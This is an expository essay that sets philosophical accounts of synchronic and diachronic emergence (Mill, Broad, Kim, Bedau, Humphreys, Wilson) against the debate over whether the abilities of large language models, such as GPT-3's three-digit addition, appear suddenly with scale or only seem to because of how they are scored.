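# Synchronic and diachronic emergence and the emergent abilities of language models

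## Emergence at one time and emergence over time

Something is emergent when it depends on the basis it arises from but is new in comparison with it. Philosophers and scientists apply the word to properties, patterns of behaviour, laws and whole theories. George Henry Lewes gave it this technical sense in *Problems of Life and Mind* (1875). Lewes distinguished emergent effects from "resultant" ones, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergence* recounts. A table's weight is resultant because we can calculate it by adding the weights of the top and the legs. We can't calculate an emergent effect this way because it differs in quality from its causes. Lewes's example was the mental life that neural processes produce.

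In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues gave the word a further use. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, they called an ability of an AI language model emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. According to the survey *Emergence* (2025), their paper has been cited more than 5,500 times. Researchers have argued ever since the paper appeared over whether such abilities appear suddenly or only seem to because of how people measure them. Part of that argument depends on the older question of what an emergent thing is supposed to be new in comparison with.

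### Dependence and novelty

An emergent item must depend on its basis and also have something new about it. If a soul did not depend on the body, it would be a separate thing. A property with nothing new about it would be the basis under another name. Karen Crowther's *As Below, So Before* (2019), a paper on whether space and time emerge from a deeper physics, adds a third condition. On Crowther's account, the emergent item depends on its basis, differs strikingly from it in quality, and stays the same under various changes in the basis. For instance, fluids made of quite different particles can flow in the same way.

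Jeremy Butterfield (2011), in *Emergence, Reduction and Supervenience*, defines emergence as behaviour that is novel and robust "relative to some appropriate comparison class". The comparison class is the most important part of this definition because a property can only be new relative to something. Butterfield concedes that people can disagree about which comparison is appropriate. The two main kinds of emergence differ in their comparison class.

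In synchronic emergence, a whole has a property that depends on its parts at the same moment and is new relative to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* introduces the subject with the example of a tornado. At any moment the tornado depends on the dust, debris and air that make it up. Yet it behaves in ways that no speck of dust does, and a meteorologist can understand it rather well without knowing any particle physics.

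In diachronic emergence, a process over time produces a property or pattern that is new relative to earlier states. In *Transformational Emergence*, Paul Humphreys gives the example of a mob, in which normally rational people assemble, influence one another for a while, and become irrational and violent.

Humphreys chose the mob because it also admits a synchronic reading, on which the group's violence at one moment is new relative to the psychology of its members. The two readings can give different answers. Once the members have changed, the group's violence may follow from what each of them is now like. It would then be new compared with that morning, but not new relative to the members' current psychology. The reverse is also possible, at least in principle. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that if God created the world this instant exactly as it is, synchronically emergent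 phenomena would exist with no history behind them.

Olivier Sartenaer (2015), in *Synchronic Vs. Diachronic Emergence*, argues that emergence, understood as a failure of explanation, always has both a synchronic and a diachronic side. By contrast, Humphreys's *Synchronic and Diachronic Emergence* holds that the two concepts differ in important ways and that no account yet unifies them. Even if Sartenaer is right, the two sides require different evidence. To learn how a crowd changed, we need earlier observations of it, while to learn how its violence relates to its members, we need to look at the members now.

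### Mill's causes and Broad's wholes

The distinction between emergence at one time and emergence over time is older than the terms "synchronic" and "diachronic". In *Of the Composition of Causes*, a chapter of *A System of Logic* (1843), John Stuart Mill asked what happens when several causes act together. In mechanics, their joint effect is the sum of their separate effects. If one force drives a body north and another drives it east, the body ends up where it would have been if the forces had acted one after the other. This rule does not hold in chemistry. Hydrogen and oxygen combine into water, which shows no trace of the properties of either gas. Mill called the laws that govern such cases heteropathic.

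All of this concerns causes and effects, so it has an order in time, from the gases to the reaction to the water. But in the same chapter Mill also discusses a whole and its parts, arguing that no knowledge of gelatine and the other substances in a tongue would let anyone predict that a tongue can taste. He had no reason to separate the question of how causes produce effects from the question of how a whole relates to its parts.

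C. D. Broad (1925), in *Mechanism and Its Alternatives*, asked only about wholes and parts. On his definition, the characteristic properties of a whole made of A, B and C in an arrangement R are emergent if every whole of that make-up has them and nobody could deduce them, even in theory, from complete knowledge of A, B and C in isolation or in other arrangements. A clock's behaviour is not emergent, because somebody who had never seen a clock could work it out from a description of the springs and wheels and the general laws of mechanics. The properties of silver chloride were emergent, as far as chemists in 1925 could tell. Silver and chlorine completely determine these properties, in the sense that the compound has them whenever the two elements combine in the right proportions and relations, but a chemist had to examine samples to find out what they were.

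Broad treats emergence as a relation that holds at a single time. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry therefore describes his account as "synchronic, noncausal" and contrasts it with Mill's, which it calls dynamical. Quantum mechanics soon explained chemical bonding, which had been Broad's best example of emergence, but his definition did not depend on that example, and most later philosophers of mind have also treated emergence as synchronic.

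### Supervenience, reduction, weak and strong

Broad's "completely determined" is close to what philosophers now call supervenience. The properties of a whole supervene on those of its parts if the whole's properties cannot differ without some difference in the parts. The parts can change without changing the whole, as when grains in a tornado swap places and the tornado stays the same. Supervenience means that the two sets of properties vary together, but it does not explain why.

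For Butterfield, one theory reduces to another if it follows logically from the other, with the help of definitions that link their vocabularies. He argues that behaviour can be deducible from a theory of the parts and still be novel and robust in comparison with them, so it is a mistake to treat emergence as the failure of reduction, as many writers do. Crowther's definition of emergence also allows emergent behaviour to be deducible in this way.

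A property is weakly emergent, in Mark Bedau's sense, if it follows from the facts about the parts but nobody can derive it without simulating the system step by step. A strongly emergent property depends on the parts but is not reducible to them and has causal powers of its own. Jaegwon Kim argued that these conditions are incompatible. In a computer program, weak emergence is possible even if the arithmetic fixes every output, whereas strong emergence would require some influence on the output that a complete account of the arithmetic leaves out.

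Strong emergence doesn't have to be synchronic, or weak emergence diachronic. Writers often pair them this way because irreducibility seems to concern levels and unpredictability seems to concern time. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Timothy O'Connor and Hong Yu Wong, who defend a form of strong emergence that is causal and unfolds over time.

### What a language model is

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and calculates which word, or fragment of a word, is likely to come next. It produces longer passages by adding a fragment to the text and repeating the calculation. The calculation is a long chain of arithmetic that uses a set of numbers, often many billions of them, called the model's weights or parameters.

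A language model's weights start out with random values. A training program then runs the model over an enormous body of text, compares its predictions with the words that actually follow, and repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to make the right continuation more probable. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, note that some writers apply the term "emergent" to every ability that develops implicitly in this way. For example, the training program has no separate target for addition. If a model learns to add, it does so as a by-product of predicting text, some of which contains sums.

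Engineers save copies of a model's weights, called checkpoints, during training, and researchers can later load and test each one like any other model. A number called the random seed determines the random choices in a training run, such as the starting weights, so two runs that differ only in their seed use the same recipe but arrive at different weights. The weights belong to components. One kind, the attention head, determines which earlier words or symbols the model uses at each position in the text. For example, when a model is partway through writing the answer to a sum, a head might bring in the two digits from the current column.

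Models also differ in scale, which Wei and colleagues measured mainly by the amount of training computation, the number of parameters and the size of the training dataset.

### Abilities as dispositions

An ability is a disposition, so to say that a model has one is to say what the model would do under certain conditions. Broad noticed that most of the properties in a chemistry book are also dispositions, because they describe what a compound does in the presence of various reagents at a given temperature and pressure. Salt in a dry jar is soluble now, even if nobody ever dissolves it. Similarly, a model with fixed weights can have the ability to add while it sits unused on a disk. Exercising the ability takes time, because the model writes its answer one fragment after another and each fragment needs its own round of calculation. Taking time in this way is not diachronic emergence, just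 as it isn't when salt takes a minute to dissolve.

Wei and colleagues begin with abilities of this kind. They used prompting, in which a tester gives a trained model an instruction and reads its output without changing any of its weights. The conditions are part of the disposition. A model may add correctly with one wording of the prompt and fail with another, and the tester also has to decide what counts as success and how often the model must achieve it. "This model can add" is therefore shorthand for a statement that specifies all of these, and people who disagree about it may be assuming different conditions or standards.

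A model's disposition to add correctly depends on its weights and the program that runs them, whatever their history. If an engineer copies the weights and program to a second computer, the copy adds just as well, though no training took place on that machine. The ability supervenes on these facts, meaning that two models with the same weights and program, tested under the same conditions, cannot differ in what they are able to do. Because this is true of every ability of every model, supervenience cannot be what makes some abilities emergent.

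### Three comparisons

Berti and colleagues remark that the definitions in use disagree more about where to look for emergence than about what it is. Suppose a large language model reliably adds three-digit numbers, including sums that require carrying. Someone who calls this ability emergent could mean that it is new relative to the model's components, to the same model earlier in training, or to a smaller model.

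The whole-part comparison sets one trained model, with its weights held fixed, beside its components. The model can add, but a single weight cannot, since it is only a number, and an attention head on its own does not produce the written answer to a sum. The ability also depends on the components, because altering enough of the weights would destroy it. The case therefore has the form of synchronic emergence, but these conditions are easy to meet. The total weight of a table belongs to none of its parts either, and Lewes rightly classed weight as resultant rather than emergent. A more interesting claim would have to describe how the components work together when the model adds, and whether someone who knew them well could have predicted the result, as with Broad's clock.

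The training-time comparison is between earlier and later checkpoints of the same model. An early checkpoint gets the sums wrong and a late one gets them right, and an unbroken series of small weight adjustments connects the two. The ability is new relative to an earlier state of the same system and arrived through a process, so it has the form of diachronic emergence. A first occurrence again proves little by itself, since something happens for the first time at every step of training. The ability's significance depends on whether it arrived gradually or abruptly, and whether earlier checkpoints showed signs of it.

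The scale comparison is between a large model that can add and a small one that cannot. Researchers trained the two separately, each from its own starting weights, so the small model is neither a component of the large one nor an earlier stage of it. The small model still cannot add after the large one has been trained. Because the comparison is between different systems, it shows neither synchronic nor diachronic emergence in the philosophers' sense.

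In an example from Mill that illustrates the difference, a certain quantity of heat makes a body expand, double the quantity melts it, and triple the quantity decomposes it. The same body goes through all of these changes, and each condition is new relative to the one before. A series of language models is more like three similar bodies that have each received a different quantity of heat. An observer could learn a good deal about how a body's condition depends on heat by comparing them, but none of the three has turned into another. Wei and colleagues adopted a general definition of emergence as what happens when "quantitative changes in a system result in qualitative changes in behavior", which fits the single heated body better than the three separate ones.

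The comparisons are easy to confuse. A graph with model size on the horizontal axis looks like a graph of growth, and developers have generally built their smaller models first, so the order of size is roughly the order of release. A larger model also has more parts, which suggests a whole that can do more than its parts. Computation and training text both accumulate within a single training run, so a graph of an ability against computation may show either many models or one model over time.

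Crowther gives the wider usage little support. Crowther allows the two sides of a diachronic comparison to hold "at different times, or otherwise under different conditions", and the second phrase alone might include models of different sizes. But Crowther goes on to explain that the system has undergone some change, and no system has changed here. Butterfield offers better support. One of Butterfield's ways of making novelty precise is to take a sequence of systems in which some parameter grows without limit, and to compare the system at the limit with those that fall short of it. Butterfield counts this comparison across systems as emergence. Researchers can therefore properly speak of emergence with scale, but they are making a third kind of comparison, which needs its own evidence.

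Findings from one comparison do not carry over to another. A large model may be able to add when every smaller model cannot, yet its checkpoints may show that the ability developed gradually throughout training. Models of every size might instead learn addition abruptly during training, and the finished models would then show no difference with scale. Neither result would show which components do the adding.

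## How Kim, Bedau, Humphreys and Jessica Wilson understand emergence

Philosophers who agree that an emergent thing depends on its basis still disagree about what makes it new. For Jaegwon Kim, a property is new if nobody could reduce it to its basis even in principle. Mark Bedau requires only that nobody can derive it without simulating the system. Paul Humphreys looks at how the thing came about, and Jessica Wilson looks at what it can cause.

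### Functional reduction

The early emergentists held that we cannot predict an emergent property from a system's parts, explain it by them or reduce it to them. In *Making Sense of Emergence*, Kim (1999) tries to derive all three claims from one idea. He grants that everything about a physical system supervenes on its complete microstructure, which consists of the system's basic particles, their own properties and the relations among them. He then asks whether the microstructure also explains a given property of the system.

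In one sense, we can predict even an emergent property. A doctor who has often seen pain accompany a certain neural state can predict pain the next time that state occurs. Kim calls this inductive prediction, and the emergentists accepted it. But they denied that someone who knew everything about neurons, but had no record of which neural states go with pain, could work out that pain would occur. Ernest Nagel's older model of reduction doesn't answer this objection, because it allows laws linking pain to neural states as premises, and the emergentists wanted an explanation of those laws.

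Kim's own model has three steps, which he illustrates with the gene. First, we define the property by its causal role, so a gene is whatever transmits characteristics from parents to offspring. Scientists then look for what plays this role, which turned out to be DNA. Finally, they need a molecular theory that explains how DNA transmits these characteristics.

Pain would be reducible in the same way if we could define it as the state that tissue damage causes and that makes a creature wince and withdraw. Suppose neuroscientists found that a neural state N fits this definition in humans. We could then deduce that Jones is in pain from the fact that Jones is in N and the laws about what causes N and what N causes. The deduction would use a definition of pain instead of a law connecting pain with neurons, and Kim points out in a later paper, *Emergence* (2006), that definitions do not count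 as premises. Jones's pain would also have exactly the same causal powers as N, so Kim sees no reason to count them as two things.

For Kim, a property is emergent only if it supervenes on its basis but cannot be reduced to it through a definition by causes and effects. Few properties qualify. Chemical and biological properties do not, and neither do perception and inference, since he thinks we can already design machines capable of both. His best candidate is the felt quality of experience, because a definition by causes and effects leaves out how pain feels. He doubts that anyone would know where to begin designing a machine with feelings, except by duplicating a system we already know to be conscious.

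Kim admits that the two conditions amount to little. Irreducibility is only the absence of a relation, and number theory is also irreducible to hydrodynamics. The classical emergentists held that nothing further explains why an emergent property supervenes on its basis. Kim still maintains that the two conditions capture what Broad and his contemporaries meant. Hilbert and Sartenaer (2026) give grounds for doubting this in *Once Upon a Time in Emergentism*. They argue that the early emergentists thought of time as productive, and that nobody can claim continuity with them while holding the now standard view of emergence. Kim notes that most of the early emergentists believed the levels of nature had evolved one after another, whereas he is interested in how the levels fit together at a single time.

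### The exclusion argument

Emergentists have usually wanted emergent properties to do something. Kim does not deny that wholes can do things that their parts cannot. A one-kilogram vase that falls from a window scatters air molecules on its way down, and no part of the vase weighs a kilogram. But weight is a resultant property. His question is whether a property that we cannot reduce could have effects of its own, and he argues that it could not. Suppose that pain and worry are both emergent, and that a pain causes a worry:

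1. The worry has a neural basis, W. Whenever W occurs the worry occurs too, whatever happened beforehand.
2. The pain can therefore cause the worry only by causing W. We accept this in practice when we take ibuprofen, which relieves pain by changing the neural state beneath it.
3. The pain has a neural basis as well, N. By the laws of nature N is enough for the pain, and the pain is enough for W, so N is enough for W.
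4. N does not cause the pain, since emergence is not a causal relation. We therefore cannot arrange the three in a chain in which N causes the pain and the pain then causes W.
5. N thus qualifies as a cause of W in its own right, and we can explain W without mentioning the pain.

Kim rejects the reply that N and the pain are both sufficient causes of W, because he finds it implausible that every such effect has two sufficient causes. Even if both were sufficient, the pain would add nothing to what N contributes. If the pain were identical to N, the problem would disappear, but the pain would then be reducible and so not emergent. Kim concludes that emergent properties, if there are any, have no effects.

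Two steps of the argument are open to challenge. O'Connor and Wong, whose version of strong emergence is causal, reject the claim that N does not cause the pain. Step 3 also assumes that whatever is sufficient by law for an effect is a cause of it. An emergentist could answer that N is sufficient for W only because N brings the pain with it. Kim anticipates this kind of answer and replies that anyone who wants to keep the pain as a cause must give a positive argument for doing so. Sydney Shoemaker's *Kim on Emergence* (2002), whose abstract appears in PhilArchive's *Results for 'diachronical emergence'*, proposes instead that particles have latent powers that show themselves only in certain combinations. The new powers of the whole would then come from its particles, though studying the particles outside those combinations would not have revealed them.

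Time matters to the argument because of "downward causation", in which a whole affects its own parts. The neurophysiologist Roger Sperry compared the mind's influence on the brain to an eddy that carries drops of water along. Kim distinguishes two readings of downward causation. On the synchronic reading, the eddy causes a molecule to have, at the same instant, the motion that helps make up the eddy. Kim thinks this is incoherent because a thing must already have a property to exercise the powers that go with it. If the molecule is still acquiring its motion, the eddy does not yet have its basis, so it does not exist and cannot cause anything.

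On the diachronic reading, the eddy now causes the molecule to move a moment later. This is not circular, and Kim finds it commonplace. When a person walks to the kitchen, for example, all their cells end up there too. But the exclusion argument also applies to this reading, since N comes before W, so an irreducible property still has no causal role.

### Derivation only by simulation

Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, finds strong emergence "uncomfortably like magic" and, worse, of no use to scientists. He sets out to define a kind of emergence that they already study. His definition applies to systems made of small parts, with a rule that determines how the state of the parts changes from one moment to the next. A large-scale state of such a system is weakly emergent if the only way to derive it from the rule and the external conditions is by simulation, which means applying the rule again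 and again. The external conditions include the system's initial state and anything that enters it from outside.

Bedau's main example is the Game of Life, a cellular automaton devised by the mathematician John Conway. It consists of a grid of cells, each alive or dead, that all change together in steps. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive. A living cell survives if two or three of its neighbours are alive, and otherwise dies. Some patterns are easy to predict. A square block of four living cells never changes. The five-cell "glider" cycles through four shapes and moves one cell diagonally every four steps, so anyone can calculate its position after a million steps with simple arithmetic.

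Another arrangement of five cells, the R pentomino, instead spreads irregularly, throwing off gliders and leaving debris behind. As far as Bedau knows, the only way to find out whether it grows for ever is to run it. The pattern settles down after 1,103 steps, in a region of 51 by 109 cells. Its limited growth is therefore weakly emergent, even though the rule and the five starting cells determine it completely.

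Kim's standard would not count the R pentomino as a case of emergence. The extent of the pattern is only a fact about which cells are alive, and he holds that a long calculation does not make a property less predictable. Bedau grants that weakly emergent states are predictable in principle, but replies that someone who "predicts" the R pentomino's behavior by running it has only observed that behavior.

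This invites the objection that weak emergence only reflects the limits of our knowledge. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* attributes the objection to Wilson in 2013 and tries to answer it. Bedau holds that the definition concerns which derivations exist, whether or not anyone has found them. Even an ideal calculator would have to go through the steps, though it would work faster than we do. Conway's proof that patterns in the Game of Life can carry out any computation gives Bedau some support, because it implies that no general procedure can determine, for every starting pattern, whether it will ever settle. But this result doesn't show that any particular pattern lacks a shortcut. Bedau concedes that he knows of no proof that the R pentomino lacks one, and he bases his claim on experience with such systems.

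In *Why diachronically emergent properties must also be salient*, Cyrille Imbert (2005) argues that Bedau's definition of weak emergence admits trivial cases. Most of the states that a complicated automaton passes through can be derived only by simulation, including many meaningless scatterings of cells. Bedau had already accepted that weak emergence is "the rule rather than the exception", and that even a knife's capacity to slice bread might qualify. He leaves it to scientists to pick out the interesting cases.

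Imbert adds a requirement of salience to Bedau's definition. A property is salient if there is some measure of the system whose best simple mathematical description changes in kind when the property appears. Suppose the number of living cells rises along a straight line for a while and then stays constant. The description changes from a sloping line to a flat one, so the levelling-off is salient. Whether a property is salient depends on which measures and descriptions we allow, and with a free choice of both we could probably make any change look salient. Imbert recognises this and discusses restrictions on each. The requirement also adds a comparison between the system before and after the property appears, which Bedau's definition lacked.

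### Patterns grown and patterns stamped

Humphreys makes a similar repair. According to Shores (2009), in *Cellular Automata and Dynamic Emergence in Humphreys "Synchronic and Diachronic Emergence"*, Humphreys requires a weakly emergent property to be non-random and to differ from every property of the system's initial state. An automaton that goes from one random arrangement to another therefore produces nothing weakly emergent, however long the simulation runs.

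Humphreys's more important argument is that whether a pattern is emergent depends on the process that made it. In his example, an automaton starts from a random arrangement of coloured cells and, after many steps, settles into the shape of a bow-tie. Somebody then carves the same shape into a stamp and presses it onto paper. Humphreys says the shape on paper "is not emergent because it is generated instantaneously". If he is right, we cannot establish whether a finished pattern is emergent by examining the pattern alone. We also cannot say that bow-ties as a type are emergent, because only particular instances, or tokens, with the right history are.

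The bow-tie never changes once it has formed, but other patterns last only because their parts keep moving. A thin layer of fluid heated from below organises itself into columns in which the same molecules circulate, and a ripple in a river keeps its shape while new water passes through it. Humphreys treats the first appearance of such a pattern as purely diachronic. Its persistence also has a synchronic side, since the stable form coexists at every moment with the moving parts that sustain it.

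### Transformation

In *Emergence* (2016), Humphreys develops a more ambitious account called transformational emergence, in which the parts of a system turn into something new. His example is a mob, whose members, he argues, have become a different kind of person and follow the laws of abnormal psychology. The group's violence plausibly reduces to what its members are now like, so we no longer need a separate, higher level for the group. Without a higher level there is no downward causation, so Kim's exclusion argument does not apply.

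The mob example would fail if neuroscientists one day explained normal and abnormal psychology by the same laws, because the members would turn out to have been the same kind of thing all along. In *Two Types of Fundamentality*, Humphreys shows what a real transformation would involve by describing an imaginary universe that behaves like a game of checkers. At first it contains only black and white particles, which move diagonally forwards and annihilate one another according to fixed laws. When a black particle reaches the far edge it becomes red, and a white one becomes blue. The coloured particles can also move backwards. They have no smaller parts, so they are as fundamental as the particles they came from, but the laws for black and white particles do not specify how they behave. An observer could find out only by waiting for some to appear. Eventually there might be no black or white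 particles left for the coloured ones to depend on.

A reader objected that a full account of a black particle has to include what it does at the edge, so red particles and their behaviour follow from the original laws. Humphreys answered that this would mean writing the properties of every future particle into the first ones as hidden dispositions. Another reader asked whether gold particles that popped into existence now and then would count as emergent. Humphreys said they would not if nothing brought them about, because emergence is a relation between two things. He added that the new thing has to result from a transformation of the old one, and that a case without such a transformation is "probably just good old fashioned causation".

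That reply depends heavily on what "transformation" means. Humphreys explains it as a change in a thing's essential properties, and allows that it may need further clarification. Peter Wyss (2023) distinguishes four possible meanings, according to the abstract on PhilArchive: addition, replacement, fusion and "transubstantiation", which he prefers. The choice matters because if the edge of the board destroys a black particle and replaces it with a red one, it is hard to see what has been transformed.

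### Is diachronic emergence a separate kind?

Wilson thinks that philosophers don't need a separate diachronic notion of emergence. *Précis of Metaphysical Emergence* (Wilson 2024) defines metaphysical emergence by two conditions. The emergent feature depends on its material basis at the same time or over the same interval, and it is to some extent autonomous in what it is and what it causes. In Weak emergence, the feature has only some of the causal powers of its basis, which is compatible with everything being physical. In Strong emergence, it has a fundamentally new power. Wilson's Weak emergence differs from Bedau's because it has nothing to do with simulation. It also offers a reply to the exclusion argument, since the pain and N do not compete if the pain's powers are among N's.

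In *On the Notion of Diachronic Emergence*, Wilson examines a sample of supposedly diachronic accounts and argues that each either fits within a broadly synchronic account or describes ordinary causation. Her argument is persuasive for the mob, because the violence depends on the members as they now are, and ordinary causes made them that way. The ripple in the river fits too, because Wilson allows dependence over an interval. Humphreys even concedes, in his reply about the gold particles, that only transformation separates his view from ordinary causation. Still, Wilson argues from a representative sample, so her argument might not cover an account outside it. Checkers World is also harder for her than the mob. The red particles depend on nothing beneath them, so they do not fit her synchronic definition, and she has to call their arrival causation. Humphreys could accept that their arrival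 was caused and still insist that the cause produced a new kind of thing with new laws.

Sartenaer's two-sided view of emergence need not contradict Wilson's, because Sartenaer is concerned with what we can explain, while Wilson is asking what exists and what it can cause. A property may depend metaphysically only on the present parts even if we can't explain it from either those parts or earlier states. Sartenaer's *Sixteen Years Later Making Sense of Emergence (Again)* makes room for both questions by arguing that anything emergent is continuous with its basis in one respect and discontinuous with it in another, which is consistent as long as the respects differ. Sartenaer and Wilson disagree instead about whether a failure to explain later states from earlier ones should be called emergence. Hilbert (2026), in *The Non-Eternalist Roots of Emergence*, adds that both camps argue over whether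 emergence requires time without saying what they take time to be.

### Can identical states differ in whether they are emergent?

In *Synchronic and Diachronic Emergence*, Humphreys argues that Bedau's definition already commits us to the view that two identical patterns can differ in whether they are emergent, depending on how they came about. He compares a grid with a sheet of paper, which is a little unfair because ink on paper follows no updating rule. A stricter test would use two copies of the same automaton. One grows the bow-tie over many steps, and somebody enters the finished bow-tie into the other as its starting state. The two grids then match cell for cell, but Bedau's definition treats them differently because it refers to the starting state. Deriving the first bow-tie takes a simulation, while the second is there at the start.

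Kim's principle that systems with the same microstructure share all their other properties appears to rule this out, but he must be thinking of properties that a thing has in itself. A forged banknote that matches a genuine one in every fibre is still a forgery, because being genuine depends on where the note came from. If being emergent also depends on history, Humphreys and Kim can both be right. The shape of the bow-tie supervenes on the cells as they are now, but whether it emerged depends on what happened earlier. We could restore supervenience by including the whole history of each grid in its basis, since the histories differ. Humphreys resists this because it fails to distinguish what someone could have deduced beforehand from what anyone could learn only afterwards.

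A historical notion of emergence cannot, however, provide what the emergentists in Kim's argument wanted. Two identical states under the same laws can do the same things, even if they arose differently and, on Humphreys's view, only one of them is emergent. The two grids follow the same rule from the same state, so they will behave identically from now on, just as a copied language model adds as well as the original. This holds even in Checkers World, where a red particle has a power that no black particle had, because a red particle that had existed from the beginning would have the same power.

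## Whether abilities appear suddenly as models grow

Kim, Bedau and Humphreys each ask what a single system can do or become, whereas the dispute over emergent abilities began with graphs in which each point is a separate model of a different scale. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) conclude that nobody could have predicted emergent abilities by extrapolating from the scores of smaller models, which lack them. On their graphs, performance stays near the level of random guessing up to a certain scale and then climbs well above that level.

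One of the best-known cases is three-digit addition by GPT-3, a family of language models that OpenAI introduced in 2020. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) reports that the GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters gave the right sum less than 1% of the time. The model with 13 billion was right 8% of the time, and the one with 175 billion was right 80% of the time. By contrast, a model's loss, which measures how poorly it predicts text in general, usually falls smoothly as models grow. According to Ganguli and colleagues, both patterns can occur together because any one task is a tiny part of what a model can output, and a small part can change quickly while the average changes slowly, just as the weather on a given day is harder to forecast than the average for a season.

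GPT-3 has no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so the steepest part of the curve is only a line joining two points. The scale at which an ability appears also depends on how developers build and train their models. Google's 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat random guessing on 14 tasks where GPT-3 and the 137-billion-parameter LaMDA did not. Wei and colleagues suggest that PaLM may have had better training data and a better design.

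### How a score can create a jump

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score answers. Suppose an answer consists of L symbols and a model gets each one right with probability p. If errors on different symbols are independent, the model gets the whole answer right with probability p^L. This is its expected score under exact-match accuracy, which gives one point for a perfect answer and zero for any other.

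If a model gets each symbol right independently with probability p, its accuracy on a five-symbol answer is about 0.03 when p is 0.5, 0.59 when p is 0.9, and 0.95 when p is 0.99. A model that gets half its symbols right therefore looks almost incapable of the task. The slope of accuracy against p is L × p^(L−1), where L is the number of symbols in the answer. This slope is about 0.3 when p is 0.5 and about 3.3 when p is 0.9, so the same small gain in p raises the better model's accuracy about ten times as much. The expected number of wrong symbols, L × (1 − p), instead falls in a straight line as p rises, and is 2.5, 0.5 and 0.05 for the same three models.

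To relate p to model size, Schaeffer and colleagues assume that the loss per symbol falls as a power of the number of parameters, N. The loss is (N/c)^α, where c is a positive constant and α is negative, and p is e^(−loss). Their argument doesn't depend on this exact formula, as long as p rises smoothly with N.

We can also apply the argument in reverse to the GPT-3 scores. If a model writes a three-digit answer one digit at a time, accuracies of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to per-digit accuracies p of about 0.22, 0.43 and 0.93. A family of models could pass through those values without any sudden change. The calculation is rough because the digits of a sum are not independent. A model that fails to carry may get several wrong at once. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that the digits are not independent but find that the formula still produces curves like the published ones.

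Multiple-choice tests create jumps in another way. A model usually scores one point if it gives the correct option the highest probability. A model that puts 30% on the correct option and 31% on a wrong one scores zero, but a tiny shift in probability from the wrong option to the correct one would give it the full point.

### Arithmetic, BIG-Bench and images

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested their explanation on the four GPT-3 models then publicly available. They asked each model to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers, and scored the same outputs in two ways. Exact-match accuracy showed the familiar jump, while token edit distance improved smoothly with model size. Token edit distance counts the symbols one would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer.

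They also generated more test questions, because a model with an accuracy of 0.1% will usually score zero on a test with 100 questions. On the larger tests, all four models did better than chance, even under exact-match scoring, and accuracy fell with the length of the answer roughly as p^L predicts.

Schaeffer and colleagues next surveyed BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests contributed by many researchers. At most 5 of its 39 preferred metrics showed any sign of emergence. In a list of emergent abilities that Jason Wei had compiled by hand, exact match and the multiple-choice score accounted for more than 92% of the cases. That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how many BIG-Bench tasks use those two scores, since a very common score would appear in most of the cases anyway. For a more direct test, they used LaMDA, whose outputs were available. Its jumps on several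 multiple-choice tasks disappeared when they replaced the usual score with the Brier score, which accounts for the probabilities a model gives to the options.

Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately produced jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. Small networks that compress and rebuild pictures made steadily smaller errors as they grew. But when the researchers counted only the pictures with an error below a chosen cut-off, an ability to rebuild pictures seemed to appear abruptly. They got a similar result by requiring another kind of network to classify several handwritten characters in a row without a mistake.

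These experiments show that a scoring method alone can create a jump, but not that every jump arose this way. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge this, and say they do not claim that language models cannot have emergent abilities. All of their results compare models of different scales, as do those of Wei and colleagues.

### Jumps under other scores

Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation in 2022. They measured the loss on the correct answers to six BIG-Bench tasks and found that it improved with scale even among small models whose accuracy was no better than chance. They accepted that accuracy can hide progress, but when they rescored three tasks with BLEU, ROUGE and BLEURT, which give partial credit for text that resembles the right answer, the jumps remained. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that partial credit does not make a score linear. In their simulations, BLEU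 and a version of ROUGE both drop steeply when the error rate per symbol rises slightly, though their reply does not cover BLEURT.

In a broader criticism of the mirage argument, Berti and colleagues doubt that edit distance measures skill at arithmetic. The sum of 4,237 and 5,487 is 9,724, and an answer of 2,724 is only one edit away but wrong by 7,000. They also object that Schaeffer and colleagues plotted the results of their larger tests on a logarithmic axis, which makes a rise from 10% to 100% look modest, and claimed a match with their formula without giving error bounds. The logarithmic axis is reasonable for checking whether small models have the low but non-zero accuracy that the formula predicts. Schaeffer and colleagues have explained why accuracy climbs so steeply, but anyone who needs correct sums will still find the largest model far more useful than the others.

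Both graphs therefore accurately describe the same outputs. Whether the ability to add appeared suddenly depends partly on whether "can add" means getting most digits right or the whole sum right.

Berti and colleagues also object to the BIG-Bench survey, in which Schaeffer and colleagues gave each combination of task, metric and model family an emergence score. The score is the gap between the best and worst results divided by the typical step from one model to the next. Berti and colleagues say that the cut-off was 100. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get only 8.5, although most people would see a jump. The cut-off looks too strict, but Wei's hand-made list did not depend on it and still contained only four metrics.

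### A threshold in training loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by pre-training loss, a measure of a model's error in predicting its training text, instead of by size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested checkpoints of each on twelve sets of questions. On eight of the sets, performance improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, which consisted of examination questions and mathematical word problems in English and Chinese, all three models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2. Performance then rose gradually, without a sudden jump.

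The bend remained when Du and colleagues measured the probability of the correct option instead of accuracy. The Brier score improved before the threshold, but they argue that this improvement did not reflect knowledge. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the probabilities a model gives and the ideal ones, which are 1 for the right option and 0 for the rest. On a question with four options, a model that is certain of a wrong answer scores 2, and one that spreads its probability evenly scores 0.75. Lower scores are better, so a model can improve a great deal just by becoming less confident in its guesses. A similar effect may have contributed to LaMDA's smooth curves.

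This study compares checkpoints of the same model during training and also compares three models of different sizes. Du and colleagues separately trained 28 smaller models, which scored close to chance on the four hard sets. Models of different sizes with the same loss performed about equally well, which suggests that size matters mainly because it helps a model reach a low loss. The loss figure of 2.2 applies only to their training text and their way of dividing it into tokens.

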